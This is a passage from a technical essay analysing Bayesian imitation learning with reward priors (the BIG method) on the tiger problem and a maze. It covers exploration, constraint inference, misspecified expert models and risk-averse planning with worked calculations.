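In the paper's tiger problem, the bounds are -100 and 10, so the penalty for failure is ten times as large as the reward for success. In a larger maze with the same two outcomes, the bounds are -0.05 and 1, so the penalty is only a twentieth of the reward. Experts in both environments go straight to the gold and never listen, so their behaviour cannot account for the 200-fold difference in the ratio. Vuorio and colleagues call the tiger bounds arbitrary but add that they reflect how undesirable it is to fail. BIG's algorithm makes the bounds a second piece of prior knowledge, about how bad failure is, and treats it as certain.

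This knowledge can be approximate. With a mean k of -0.1 and an r_max of 10, any r_min from about -340 to -60 leads to the same plan. The demonstrations also contribute more in problems with many states, where the inferred rewards determine how the states between the two extremes compare.

The rescaling also adds a constant, which the terminal state has to receive as well. With the values in the table above, the agent would then get about -30 at every step after the game ends. Once BIG had set the reward for a hint to -1, listening forever would be far better than opening either door. The designer should therefore keep the terminal reward at 0 and choose the bounds relative to it. The maze doesn't have this problem, because the agent returns to the grid after each treasure and the task never ends.

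### Who could know where exploring is safe

Vuorio and colleagues assume that the designer knows which pairs are exploratory, and they acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in harder problems. In the tiger problem, the list of pairs follows from how they built the game, but somebody has to work it out for an orchard or a set of ledges.

BIG lets the imitator enter any state, whether or not it is on the list. But an unvisited state that is not on the list keeps its inferred reward, which is often low enough that the imitator avoids it.

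A program could search the simulator for candidate states that no expert visits and that change the belief about θ. In the tiger problem, it would find the two hint states. It would also find the tiger, because meeting the tiger reveals which door it was behind. A person would still have to specify which of these states are safe to visit, in this case only the hint states.

Methods that learn safety constraints from demonstrations tend to forbid too much. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tested one such method on a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of expert, one that prefers grass and one that prefers rocks. Neither can enter water. From ten recordings of each expert, the method correctly inferred that water is forbidden, but it also forbade several harmless cells that neither expert had visited.

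The program considers forbidding each unvisited cell and keeps the rules that make the recordings sufficiently more probable. Any rule against something the expert could have done but didn't makes the recordings more probable. In the tiger problem, with β = 1 and the true rewards, a rule against listening would make each recording about 1.34 times as probable, and ten recordings together about 18 times as probable.

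A better approach is to forbid only highly rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but didn't. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) do this in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They note that it still typically forbids everything the expert didn't do, so they use demonstrations of several tasks to narrow the constraints. This helps with a hint state only if an expert passes through it in at least one of the tasks.

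Other methods get evidence about states beyond the demonstrations from extra recordings, which can be dangerous to collect. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by learning a model of the environment near the demonstrations and using it to generate variations that would have earned more reward. If the expert passed up one of these variations, it probably breaks a constraint. An expert who knows where the tiger is would earn less by listening, so this reasoning can't show whether listening is forbidden or safe.

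Vuorio and colleagues suggest deriving the list from the safe behaviour of non-expert agents. In the orchard, these agents could be trainees who handle the fruit gently but pick badly. The designer would list what the trainees do and the experts don't, such as turning a fruit on the branch. In a continuous state space, two runs almost never visit exactly the same state, so the designer would have to estimate how densely the safe runs cover each region and list the regions with enough coverage.

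Whether a behaviour is safe can depend on what the agent knows. Someone who can see a ledge can safely walk right beside it, but the same path may be unsafe for a robot that can't see the ledge. So the safe behaviour should come from agents that know no more about θ than the imitator does.

A safe run shows that a whole pattern of behaviour is safe, but not that each state in it is safe for any length of time. A robot may pass a hot oven safely in a second but be damaged if it stands there for a minute. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore works with sets of policies instead of lists of states, and describes each policy by the expected discounted total of each feature it collects. If the constraints are upper limits on total costs, and the costs are linear in the features, then any policy whose feature totals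 are a weighted average of those of safe demonstrations is also safe. This holds even if the demonstrators aren't good at the task.

Lindner and colleagues also proved that no larger set is guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For every policy outside the set, there are rewards and constraints under which all the demonstrations are optimal but the policy is unsafe. In the tiger problem, the experts' total for hints is zero, as is every weighted average of such totals, so their recordings can't guarantee that listening even once is safe. Adding recordings of a safe agent that listens ten times would extend the set to some policies that listen, but limit how much they listen.

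An agent can also use a cautious policy directly, without turning it into a list. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a policy that is safe but not very good, obtained from existing data or a simulator. The agent explores where its model predicts it can do better safely, and falls back on the cautious policy when it needs to. The designer then has to find one policy that is safe as a whole, which may be easier than judging thousands of states one at a time.

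## How the imitator explores once deployed

When the imitator is deployed, its reward function is already complete, but it still doesn't know the context θ. Each action brings some reward, and what happens next may reveal which context the imitator is in. A *Bayes-optimal policy* accounts for both the reward and the information, and has the highest expected return under the imitator's beliefs.

### Making the belief part of the state

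A policy that depends only on the current state can't solve the tiger problem. The imitator is in the hint state T₁ whether it has heard the tiger behind door 1 once or five times in a row, but it should listen again after one hint and open door 2 after five.

BIG therefore plans in a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, a model that Michael Duff described in 2002. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain, this model extends the state to a pair, made up of the physical state s and the agent's current belief. In BIG, the belief b gives a probability b(θ) to each context. After each step, the imitator uses Bayes' theorem as before to update b to a new belief b′. To predict where an action will lead, it averages over the contexts it considers possible:

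P(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ b(θ) P(s′ | s, a, θ)

The best expected return from a state and belief then satisfies

V(s, b) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′)]

A hint's value comes through b′ in the last term. Entering T₁ brings a reward of -1, but the imitator is then more likely to choose the right door, so V(T₁, b′) can be well above V at the start. The equation contains no bonus for curiosity, so if a hint could never change which door the imitator opens, listening would only bring the penalty and delay the gold.

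Over a whole deployment, the policy π should maximise

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where the average covers the contexts, each weighted by its prior probability, and everything that can happen in them. The policy may use the whole history of states and actions.

Exploration after deployment differs from the trial and error of training. The imitator learns its policy in the simulator, where it can open thousands of wrong doors without harm. Vuorio and colleagues train it with DQN, in which a neural network learns to estimate Q-values. All of the imitator's actions are random at the start of training, and 5% are random by the end. After deployment the policy stays the same, and only the belief about θ changes.

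The same policy handles cases without an imitation gap. If the tiger was behind door 2 in 999 of 1,000 simulated games, a hint could hardly improve the imitator's odds, so it would open door 1 at once, as an expert would.

### Counting hints in the tiger problem

We assume hints are right 85% of the time and ignore discounting for now. A hint for one door cancels a hint for the other, so the belief depends only on the difference between the number of hints for each door.

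Each extra hint in the lead multiplies the odds that the door is safe by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. With a lead of n, the chance of meeting the tiger is therefore

e = 1 / (1 + 5.67ⁿ)

and opening the door is worth 10 - 110e. Reaching that lead takes n(1 - 2e)/0.7 hints on average, where 0.7 is how far an average hint moves the lead towards the right door (0.85 - 0.15).

| Open at a lead of | Chance of the tiger | Worth of opening | Average number of hints | Total if a hint's reward is -1 | Best plan if a hint's reward is |
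|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | -45 | 0 | -45 | below -38.5 |
| 1 | 15% | -6.5 | 1 | -7.5 | -38.5 to -7.8 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 | -7.8 to -1.75 |
| 3 | 0.55% | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 | -1.75 to -0.34 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 | -0.34 to -0.06 |

The ranges in the last column come from comparing neighbouring rows. Waiting for a lead of three instead of two raises the value of opening by 2.72 and takes 1.55 more hints on average, so waiting is better if the penalty for a hint is below 2.72/1.55, or 1.75.

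The equation for V gives the same answer one decision at a time. At a lead of two, opening a door is worth 6.7. If the imitator listens again, the hint agrees with probability 0.83, and opening is then worth 9.4. Otherwise the lead drops to one, where continuing with the best plan is worth 6.2. After the penalty of 1 is subtracted, listening is worth about 7.8, so the imitator should listen. At a lead of three, opening is worth 9.4 and listening only about 8.6, so it should open a door.

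The imitator stops after the first three hints if they agree, which happens in 62% of games. In the others it needs at least five hints.

With γ at 0.99, the range for a lead of three shifts slightly and corresponds to a mean k between -0.17 and -0.024. The designer's estimate can therefore vary by a factor of seven within this range without changing the plan.

An imitator that follows the best plan earns 5.2 on average without discounting, while an expert earns 10. Listening accounts for 4.2 of the difference, and occasionally opening the tiger's door accounts for the other 0.6. No policy that relies on these hints can eliminate the difference. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that a Bayes-optimal policy generally earns less than the policy that would be best if the agent knew its environment, because the agent may need extra actions to gather information.

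The rule of listening until a belief crosses a threshold applies beyond these numbers. According to *Convex Is Back* (2025), which uses the tiger problem to test a learning method, a single threshold is optimal when the agent plays the game once or repeats it forever. When the agent repeats the game a finite number of times, the best policy depends on that number.

The threshold also depends on how much time is left. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), an agent with one move left is indifferent between listening and opening a door when it is 90% sure where the tiger is. That agent can't use what it hears, so it would listen only to avoid opening a door, and at 90% both actions have an expected reward of -1. An agent with unlimited time should keep listening even at 97%, because it can still use what it hears.

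### How far ahead the imitator has to plan

An exact solution to the tiger problem is easy to compute because so few beliefs are possible. Ten hints can arrive in 1,024 sequences, but they produce only 11 different leads. In general, the number of possible beliefs grows much faster. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that an agent that has to learn its environment's transition probabilities can face up to |S|ᵗ combinations of state and belief after t steps, where |S| is the number of states. With six states and ten steps, that is about 60 million. Practical planners therefore take shortcuts, some of which remove the agent's incentive to gather information, as it does by listening in the tiger problem.

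One popular shortcut is to draw a context at random from the current belief, act as if it were the true one, and draw again from time to time. In the tiger problem, an imitator using this method never listens, because the best action in either context is to open a door. It would pick a door at random, as it does after behavioural cloning. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that this method can't deliberately choose an action that only provides information.

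Another shortcut is to look a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose the imitator has heard one hint and assumes that it must open a door right after the next one. If the second hint agrees with the first, the imitator opens the door it already favoured. If the hints disagree, both doors are equally likely to be safe, so switching doesn't help. The second hint can't improve the choice, so the imitator opens a door after the first hint and meets the tiger in 15% of games.

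A second hint is useful only because a third can follow it. If the imitator plans two hints ahead, listening at a lead of one is worth 2.1, compared with -6.5 for opening, so it keeps listening. At a lead of two it stops, one hint too early. An imitator that plans three hints ahead, and replans after each one, finds the best rule and waits for a lead of three. In larger environments, designers rarely know in advance how far ahead the imitator needs to plan.

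DQN doesn't need a fixed planning depth, because during training its estimates of later rewards gradually affect its estimates for earlier actions. But it doesn't guarantee the best policy. If the lead rarely reached two during training, the network's estimate of another hint's value at that lead may be poor.

Even a good planner needs an accurate belief. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a language model played 40 tiger games of up to 20 steps. When the prompt contained the exact posterior, the model listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door and succeeded in 95% of games. A version that tracked its belief in ordinary language behaved exactly like one with no belief, and both had a negative average return.

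The 95% success rate is probably partly luck. If the hints were right 85% of the time, as in the standard version of the problem, no rule that listens so rarely could succeed in more than about 88% of games in the long run. Another test in the same paper gives clearer evidence that the belief matters. When the hints no longer updated the belief, it stayed at 50%, and in 23 of 25 games the model was still listening when time ran out.

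### BIG in the tiger problem

Vuorio and colleagues tested BIG in the tiger problem, with hints that are right 85% of the time and γ set to 0.99. They gave k a uniform prior and varied the prior's mean. For each mean, they trained imitators from 10 random seeds and measured how often the imitators reached the treasure and how many times they listened. For comparison, they trained imitators on the inferred rewards without the prior on k.

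As the mean of k rose towards 1, the imitators listened more and reached the treasure more often. At a mean of exactly 1, just outside the range BIG allows, some never stopped listening. Without the prior on k, the inferred rewards did not produce the exploration the task requires.

Vuorio and colleagues conclude that BIG learns the Bayes-optimal policy for any prior. The trend supports this, but many suboptimal policies would also listen more when listening has a higher reward. The hand calculation gives a stricter test, because a Bayes-optimal imitator opens a door at a fixed lead. Its long-run success rate therefore has to jump from 50% to 85%, 97.0% and 99.5% as k rises, with no values in between unless two plans are equally good.

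Another useful measurement would be how confident a trained imitator is when it opens a door. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020) measured this for a different planner by fitting a simple rule to recorded tiger games and reading off the minimum confidence at which the planner opens a door. For BIG, this method should give a minimum between 97% and 99.5% when the prior implies a penalty of 1 per hint.

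### Why the scale of k can shift

In the experiment, endless listening appeared only at a mean of 1, although by the hand calculation it should appear at any k above 0.01, because the hints would then bring in more than the gold.

A likely explanation is the reward of the terminal state. The hand calculation fixes it at 0, but in the experiment the program learns a weight for this state too. Opening a door immediately gets the expert to the terminal state one step earlier than listening first, so a high terminal reward helps explain why the expert never listens.

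If the rewards are inferred from 100 recordings as before, but with a free weight for the terminal state, that state gets the highest reward. After rescaling to the range from -100 to 10, the terminal state has a reward of 10, the gold about -4 and the tiger -100. The imitator then receives 10 per step once the game is over, so how attractive a hint is depends on how it compares with that. The table shows how this changes the scale of the rewards.

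| Best plan at γ = 0.99 | k if the terminal reward is 0 | k if the program learns the terminal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door at random | below -3.9 | below -2.4 |
| Open at a lead of 1 | -3.9 to -0.78 | -2.4 to 0.30 |
| Open at a lead of 2 | -0.78 to -0.17 | 0.30 to 0.83 |
| Open at a lead of 3 | -0.17 to -0.024 | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| Wait for a longer lead | -0.024 to 0.01 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Never stop listening | above 0.01 | above 0.99 |

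The last column matches what Vuorio and colleagues describe, with more listening as k approaches 1 and endless listening at 1. This remains an inference, because they don't list the rewards their program learned for this problem. They also normalise the rewards before training, which could shift the scale again if the normalisation adds a constant and the simulated game stops at the terminal state.

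If the explanation is right, a designer who doesn't fix the terminal reward has to look at the learned rewards before choosing k. With the true k of -0.1 and a terminal reward of 0, the imitator waits for a lead of three before opening a door. With the same k and the learned terminal reward, it opens a door after a single hint and meets the tiger in 15% of games.

### BIG in a maze

The second test of the prior on k takes place in a grid with two doors, one leading to gold and the other to a tiger. The imitator sees an overhead image of the grid. It starts midway between the doors and can move in four directions or listen in any cell. After going through a door, it returns to the grid for another round with the same θ. The expert always takes the shortest path to the gold.

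Vuorio and colleagues compared three reward functions, with eight random seeds for each. They wrote the first by hand to explain the expert's behaviour. The second came from IRL alone, and the third, used by BIG, combined the IRL reward with a k of 0.01. They scored all the resulting policies by the handwritten reward. BIG's imitator learned a policy similar to the one trained directly on the handwritten reward. The imitator trained on the IRL reward alone chose its first door at random.

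The maze is larger than the tiger problem but in some ways easier. In the paper's main text, the result of listening is random, but in the appendix it shows the true θ. If the appendix is right, one hint is enough, and the imitator never has to weigh conflicting evidence. A wrong guess also matters less, because the penalty for meeting the tiger is small and the imitator can go to the correct door in the next round.

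A k of 0.01 makes listening slightly rewarding here, which does little harm as long as walking to the gold gives more reward per step. If a round takes ten steps and the other cells have a reward of 0, the gold gives an average of 0.1 per step, ten times as much as listening. With a k above about 0.1, the imitator would get more reward by listening forever. This agrees with the finding that some values of k led to too much exploration, others to too little, and a middle range to about the right amount.

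Too little exploration is harder to explain. The bounds on k limit the penalty for listening to at most 0.05, which is small compared with the gold the imitator misses or delays by walking to the wrong door. One possible cause is the rewards the program learned for the other cells. Another is that DQN didn't find the best policy for those values of k.

The maze experiment, which Vuorio and colleagues present as evidence that BIG scales to images, supports that claim more for the policy than for the inferred rewards. The rewards were learned using a feature for every state the imitator can visit, so this step didn't require recognizing similar states from images. The experiment took about an hour on servers with eight graphics cards.

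### When the imitator has to learn how to read a hint

In these experiments too, Vuorio and colleagues supplied the exact formula for inferring the context. A robot in an orchard would have to learn how a fruit's appearance relates to its ripeness, and mistakes in what it learned would affect when it stops inspecting.

Suppose the imitator in the tiger problem believes that hints are right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 85%. With a penalty of 1 per hint, it opens a door once the hints that the door is safe outnumber the hints that it isn't by two, because it puts the chance of a tiger there at 0.28%. The actual chance is 3.0%, about 11 times as high. The imitator is far too confident, even though its reward function is correct and its plan is right for the accuracy it assumes.

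An agent can learn such a model if it can play many games. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) tested this in a tiger game that, like BIG's, ends when the agent opens a door. The agent starts without knowing the game's exact model and updates its beliefs about the model between games. In all three versions of the game, its total shortfall compared with the best policy grew more slowly than the number of games. An imitator among ledges can't learn this way in the real world because it may not survive the early games, so its model has to come from the simulator.

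There is some evidence that learned models can work. In an earlier chapter of the thesis, Vuorio trained imitators to infer a hidden context from what happens after each action, in three simulated control tasks. In one task, the imitator had to discover which control fired which engine of a lunar lander. The imitators did as well as ones that could consult the expert throughout training in two of the tasks, and came close in the third. But wrong guesses about the context did little harm in those tasks, and nobody has shown that the method works together with BIG.

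Another limitation of the BIG experiments is that Vuorio and colleagues compare BIG only with maximum-entropy IRL, the training condition without a prior on k. They do so because most other methods for the imitation gap need the true reward or extra information about the expert. They could still have tested a simple rule that needs neither, such as listening until the belief passes 99% and then copying the expert. In the tiger problem, that rule is the best plan. BIG calculates the threshold from the rewards, an advantage that would matter more in a task with many kinds of hint and many ways to fail.

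Vuorio and colleagues also write in their abstract that BIG still behaves optimally when there is no imitation gap. That follows from the theory if the inferred rewards are good enough, but they describe every environment they tested as requiring exploration.

Vuorio lists the BIG chapter as unpublished and unsubmitted in late 2024, and concludes that the thesis's results are limited to relatively small problems. As of December 2026, no direct successor seems to have tested BIG in a larger environment. Research on reward priors has continued with a different aim. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), for example, develops priors that don't favour any particular expert policy, so that an imitator can transfer the expert's behaviour to a new environment.

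Work on privileged experts mostly changes the training objective or the expert instead. *Racing the Clock* (2026), which trains agents to find objects in buildings, discusses several such methods but not BIG. It compares demonstrations from a planner that is given the object's location with those from a planner that must search room by room. The second planner's demonstrations include the searching that a fully informed expert would skip.

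## When the prior is wrong, and how caution can be added

Even with accurate beliefs, the imitator in the tiger problem opens the tiger's door in 0.55% of games, or about one in 183. It accepts this risk because gathering more hints would lose more reward than it would save. A Bayes-optimal policy is best on average by the imitator's own beliefs, but it can still cause harm. A robot that took the same risk at each of 100 ledges would have a 42% chance of falling at least once.

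If the beliefs are wrong, the policy may not even be good on average. In BIG, the designer sets the reward for exploring, lists the states where the imitator may explore, decides how bad failure is and chooses a model of how the expert acts. The designer can get any of these wrong.

### Four errors in the tiger problem

The table shows how each error affects an imitator whose hints are right 85% of the time, with discounting ignored. One row adds an action that lets the agent peek around the doors, which always reveals where the tiger is. The designer lists peeking as safe, with a reward of -1, but the tiger often attacks, and the actual average reward is -50.

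| Belief | Truth | Imitator's plan | Total it expects | Total it gets | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hint's reward is -10 | -1 | Open at a lead of 1 | -16.5 | -7.5 | 5.2 |
| A hint's reward is -1 | -10 | Open at a lead of 3 | 5.2 | -33 | -16.5 |
| The reward for peeking is -1 | -50 | Peek, then open the right door | 9 | -40 | 5.2 |
| The tiger's reward is -100 | -10,000 | Open at a lead of 3 | 5.2 | -49 | 1.1 |
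| The tiger's reward is -10,000 | -100 | Open at a lead of 5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| The expert's β is 0.2 | 0.02 | Open at a lead of 1 | 7.3 | -7.5 | 5.2 |

An imitator that overestimates the penalty for a hint by a factor of ten meets the tiger in 15% of games, and one that underestimates it by the same factor asks for too many hints. The worst case is when the designer thinks listening is slightly rewarding. With a reward of 0.5 per hint and γ at 0.99, the imitator never stops listening. If the true penalty is 1, its total reward is -99, which is worse than opening a door at random.

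Listing a dangerous state as safe also removes a protection, because BIG overwrites the low reward that IRL had inferred for it, which would have kept the imitator from peeking. If the simulator includes later harm, such as a fall that ends in a separate "broken" state with a low reward, the planner can still predict it, but not harm from being in the listed state itself.

Underestimating the penalty for failure loses more reward than any other error in the table. An imitator that uses a tiger reward of -100 opens a door at a lead of three, where it calculates an expected reward of about 9.4 from opening. If the tiger's reward is really -10,000, opening is worth 10 - 0.0055 × 10,010, or about -45, and the hints bring the total down to -49. Waiting for a lead of five would have given a total of 1.1.

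The opposite error loses only 2.3, because each hint added to the lead divides the odds of meeting the tiger by 5.67. Even an imitator that assumed a reward of minus a billion for meeting the tiger would open a door once the lead reached 12, after about 17 hints. A designer who is unsure how bad failure is should therefore lean towards the larger penalty, at least where gathering information loses this little reward.

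The last row shows a wrong model of the expert. Suppose that the expert can only open doors and opens the wrong one in a tenth of the recordings. If better actions are exponentially more likely, then

log(0.9 / 0.1) = β × 0.99 × (reward of gold - reward of tiger)

The estimated gap between the rewards is 111 when β is 0.02, close to the true 110, but only 11 when β is 0.2. The tiger's reward then appears to be barely below zero, and if the designer has fixed the penalty for a hint at 1, the imitator opens a door after a single hint. BIG avoids this mistake because its rescaling brings the gap back to 110 for any β, provided the designer's bounds are right.

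### Why more recordings don't help

In *MAVRL*, which combines several kinds of human feedback, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) note that demonstrations constrain the reward only along the expert's own behaviour. More recordings of an expert who never listens, peeks or meets the tiger would therefore not correct the designer's error. Deployment doesn't correct it either, because BIG's imitator never observes a reward, so an imitator that peeks and is attacked by the tiger will peek again in the next game.

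If the model of the expert is wrong, more recordings can make the inferred reward less accurate. The program in the earlier example wrongly assumes a β of 1, and its prior on the hint's reward has a mean of -1 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable reward is -3.6 after 100 recordings without listening, -7.3 after 10,000 and -11.5 after a million. This error can affect BIG only in unvisited states that are not on its list.

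The program can also be wrong about which actions the expert could take. If the expert had no way to listen, the fact that it didn't listen is not evidence about its reward function, but a program that assumes it could have listened will infer a penalty for listening. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that errors about the available choices can be catastrophic.

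*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) describes how a Bayesian learner can fail when it fully trusts its expert. The expert may sometimes pick a wrong action. In a more extreme case, an adversarial expert supplies examples that steer the learner's beliefs towards the worst possible conclusion.

Skalse and Abate point to a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, in general, a single set of recordings does not determine both the expert's reward and the expert's habits, even if the program picks the simplest combined explanation. For example, an expert who avoids hints because they are unpleasant leaves the same recordings as one who avoids them out of habit.

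### How far a wrong model of the expert can lead

Skalse and Abate write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the standard models of experts are wrong in most applications. In their 2024 paper, they examine how much a small mistake in the model matters. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the truth is very weak.

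A wrong β is harmless by this measure because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number, which keeps their order the same. But the tiger problem shows that when the designer sets one reward by hand and a program infers the others, multiplying only the inferred rewards changes the best plan.

Skalse and Abate proved that no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe in every case, because potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only at the discount factor it was built for. In their example, an agent can go to a goal directly or through a halfway state. Shaping adds 990 to the reward for entering the halfway state and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. An expert with a γ of 0.99 acts exactly as before, so an imitator can't detect the change from the expert's recordings. For an imitator with a γ of 0.98, the change makes the detour worth 10 more.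 Larger changes to the rewards would produce larger distortions, however close the two discount factors are.

They proved the same for errors in the transition probabilities, if rewards can depend on an action's outcome. Two reward functions can give the same average reward for every move on a slippery grid, while on a dry grid one rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left. Small errors in the expert's action frequencies can also reverse the inferred order of policies, because a partly random expert who slightly likes something acts almost identically to one who slightly dislikes it.

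These are worst cases, and a prior can exclude many of them. A designer who gives each reward a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 10 has practically ruled out rewards of 990 and -1,000. Skalse and Abate suggest analysing such cases by choosing a set of reward functions that contains the true one with high probability. If inference is robust within that set, the error is small with the same probability. This holds only if the prior puts most of its probability near the truth.

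A milder version of the discounting error can make the designer's check that an expert would still ignore the hints unreliable. If the designer thinks the expert's γ is 0.9, any reward below 1 passes the check, including a reward of 0.5, which makes an imitator with a γ of 0.99 listen forever.

Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with finding out what people want. They point out that a wrong reward is acceptable for imitation if it leads to good behaviour. An imitation gap makes it harder to get good behaviour from a wrong reward.

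A later paper, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a more encouraging result. It assumes only that some reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour. In a new environment, the learned reward then adds no more error than the expert's shortfall, apart from the usual error from limited data. If the β assumed for the expert is wrong, that shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so small mistakes do little harm. The paper excludes experts who never act at random, such as the one in the tiger problem, because their behaviour doesn't identify the reward well enough.

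### Planning for the bad cases

A designer who expects some of these errors can make the imitator cautious about its uncertainty about the reward. BIG plans with the average reward, but it could instead evaluate a policy's return under each possible reward function and give more weight to the low returns.

Let X be a policy's expected return when the reward function is drawn from the posterior. The *value at risk* at the 10% level is the return that the policy falls below for the worst tenth of reward functions. It doesn't say how far below. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does, because it is the average return over that worst tenth:

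CVaR = E[X | X ≤ value at risk]

If ten reward functions are equally likely, and a policy returns 10 under nine of them and -100 under the tenth, its average return is -1 and its CVaR at the 10% level is -100.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced a method called BROIL that chooses the policy with the highest value of

λ × (average return) + (1 - λ) × CVaR

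With λ at 1, the imitator cares only about the average, as BIG's does. With λ at 0, it cares only about the worst cases. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is computationally intractable in general, but CVaR can be rewritten in a form that avoids the difficulty. For the worst 10%, it equals

max over σ: σ - E[max(0, σ - X)] / 0.1

A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so the problem becomes a linear program. Brown and colleagues solved versions with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

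The first test of BROIL used a prior and no demonstrations. In it, a factory must decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Replacement is expensive, while doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being ruinous. The policy never replaced parts with λ at 1, but with λ at 0 it always replaced them in the machine's last stage and sometimes in the two stages before. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the worst cases while slightly lowering the average return.

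In another test, the demonstrator avoids red cells on a grid, but the single demonstration doesn't show how bad they are. The policy that is best for the average reward takes a shortcut through red cells. The policy with the best CVaR also crosses one red cell, because white cells might be penalized too and the longer route has more of them. BROIL avoids red cells completely only when it measures returns relative to the demonstrator, who never entered one. Caution about the reward therefore doesn't always keep the imitator away from unfamiliar states.

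*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL so that it no longer needs a linear program. Its advantage over other methods was largest when there were few demonstrations and the reward was very ambiguous.

This kind of caution relies on the posterior, so errors in the posterior affect it too. Brown and Niekum used the value at risk to bound how much worse a policy is than the best one. They tested the bound on 200 random grids with a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time. The bound was almost always correct when the program assumed a β between 1 and 10, but with a β of 50 the program treated the random actions as deliberate and often underestimated the loss. No value of λ can help with a reward function that the prior excludes. If the designer fixes the tiger's reward at -100, the worst cases won't include the possibility that it is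 -10,000.

BROIL also does not account for bad luck, because X is already an average over everything that can happen under one reward function, including meeting the tiger. An imitator that is certain of its rewards would act the same at every λ and would still open the wrong door in 0.55% of games. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

### How much caution gains in practice

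In the QVIRL experiments of August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues compared two policies on each of the 100 random grids described earlier, one computed for the average reward and one for the worst 10% of the posterior. They scored all policies with ValueWalk's samples, again on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the best one.

| Policy | True return | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
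|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | -22.2 | 5.4 | -86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly best policy | 100.0 | 64.0 | -4.1 |

Adding caution raised QVIRL's worst-case score by 0.7, less than its standard error, and lowered its average over the posterior by almost 17. ValueWalk did somewhat better, gaining 2.2 in the worst case and losing 4.4 on average. Bajgar and colleagues take the difference as a sign that QVIRL approximates the extremes of the posterior, which a cautious planner depends on, less well than its mean. AVRIL gained a great deal on every measure, but only because its ordinary policy was worse than random.

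The last row matters most for an imitation gap. The truly optimal policy has a worst-case score of -4.1, far below the scores of the imitators trained with ValueWalk and QVIRL. The demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 states, and the optimal policy does not avoid the others, where the posterior still allows penalties. These grids have no hidden context, so an imitator can do well by staying near the expert's path. In the tiger problem, an imitator that stayed near that path would miss the hints, which lie off it.

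### When caution stops the imitator from looking

Unlike BIG's imitator, a cautious imitator takes the spread of the prior on k into account. Its worst cases are those where the penalty for hints is largest, so it acts as if the penalty were the average of the highest tenth of the penalties it considers possible. The table shows this, with the gold worth 10, for the three priors with a mean of -0.1 that BIG's imitator treats alike.

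| Prior on k | Penalty BIG uses | Penalty for the worst 10% | BIG's plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly -0.1 | 1 | 1 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 3 |
| Uniform from -0.2 to 0 | 1 | 1.9 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 2 |
| 99% at 0, 1% at -10 | 1 | 10 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 1 |

The more uncertain the designer is about the hints, the sooner the cautious imitator opens a door. Under the last prior, it meets the tiger in 15% of games instead of 0.55%. Compared with BIG's plan, it does about 16 worse in the 99% of cases where hints carry no penalty and about 308 better in the remaining 1%. That may be a reasonable trade if the worst cases matter most, but few people would call the resulting behaviour careful. Brown and colleagues similarly warn that a self-driving car could become so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway.

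The objection is weaker when the imitator has another way to get the information. Suppose the designer is 95% sure that peeking has a reward of -1 but allows a 5% chance that it is -50. The average penalty is 3.45, so peeking and opening the right door is worth about 6.6. That is more than the 5.2 from listening, so BIG's imitator would peek. In the worst 10% of cases, the average penalty is 25.5 and the same plan is worth -15.5, so a cautious imitator would listen instead. With BROIL's combined objective, the imitator would listen at any λ below about 0.94. Listening is worth about 1.4 less on average, but it avoids the possible reward of -50.

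Uncertainty about the tiger has the opposite effect from uncertainty about hints. If the tiger's reward is -100 with 90% probability and -10,000 otherwise, an imitator that plans with the average waits for a lead of four, while one that plans for the worst 10% waits for five. A designer could therefore be cautious about the rewards for failure and use the mean for a hint that nothing else can replace. BIG would first need a prior over how bad failure is, in place of its current fixed bound.

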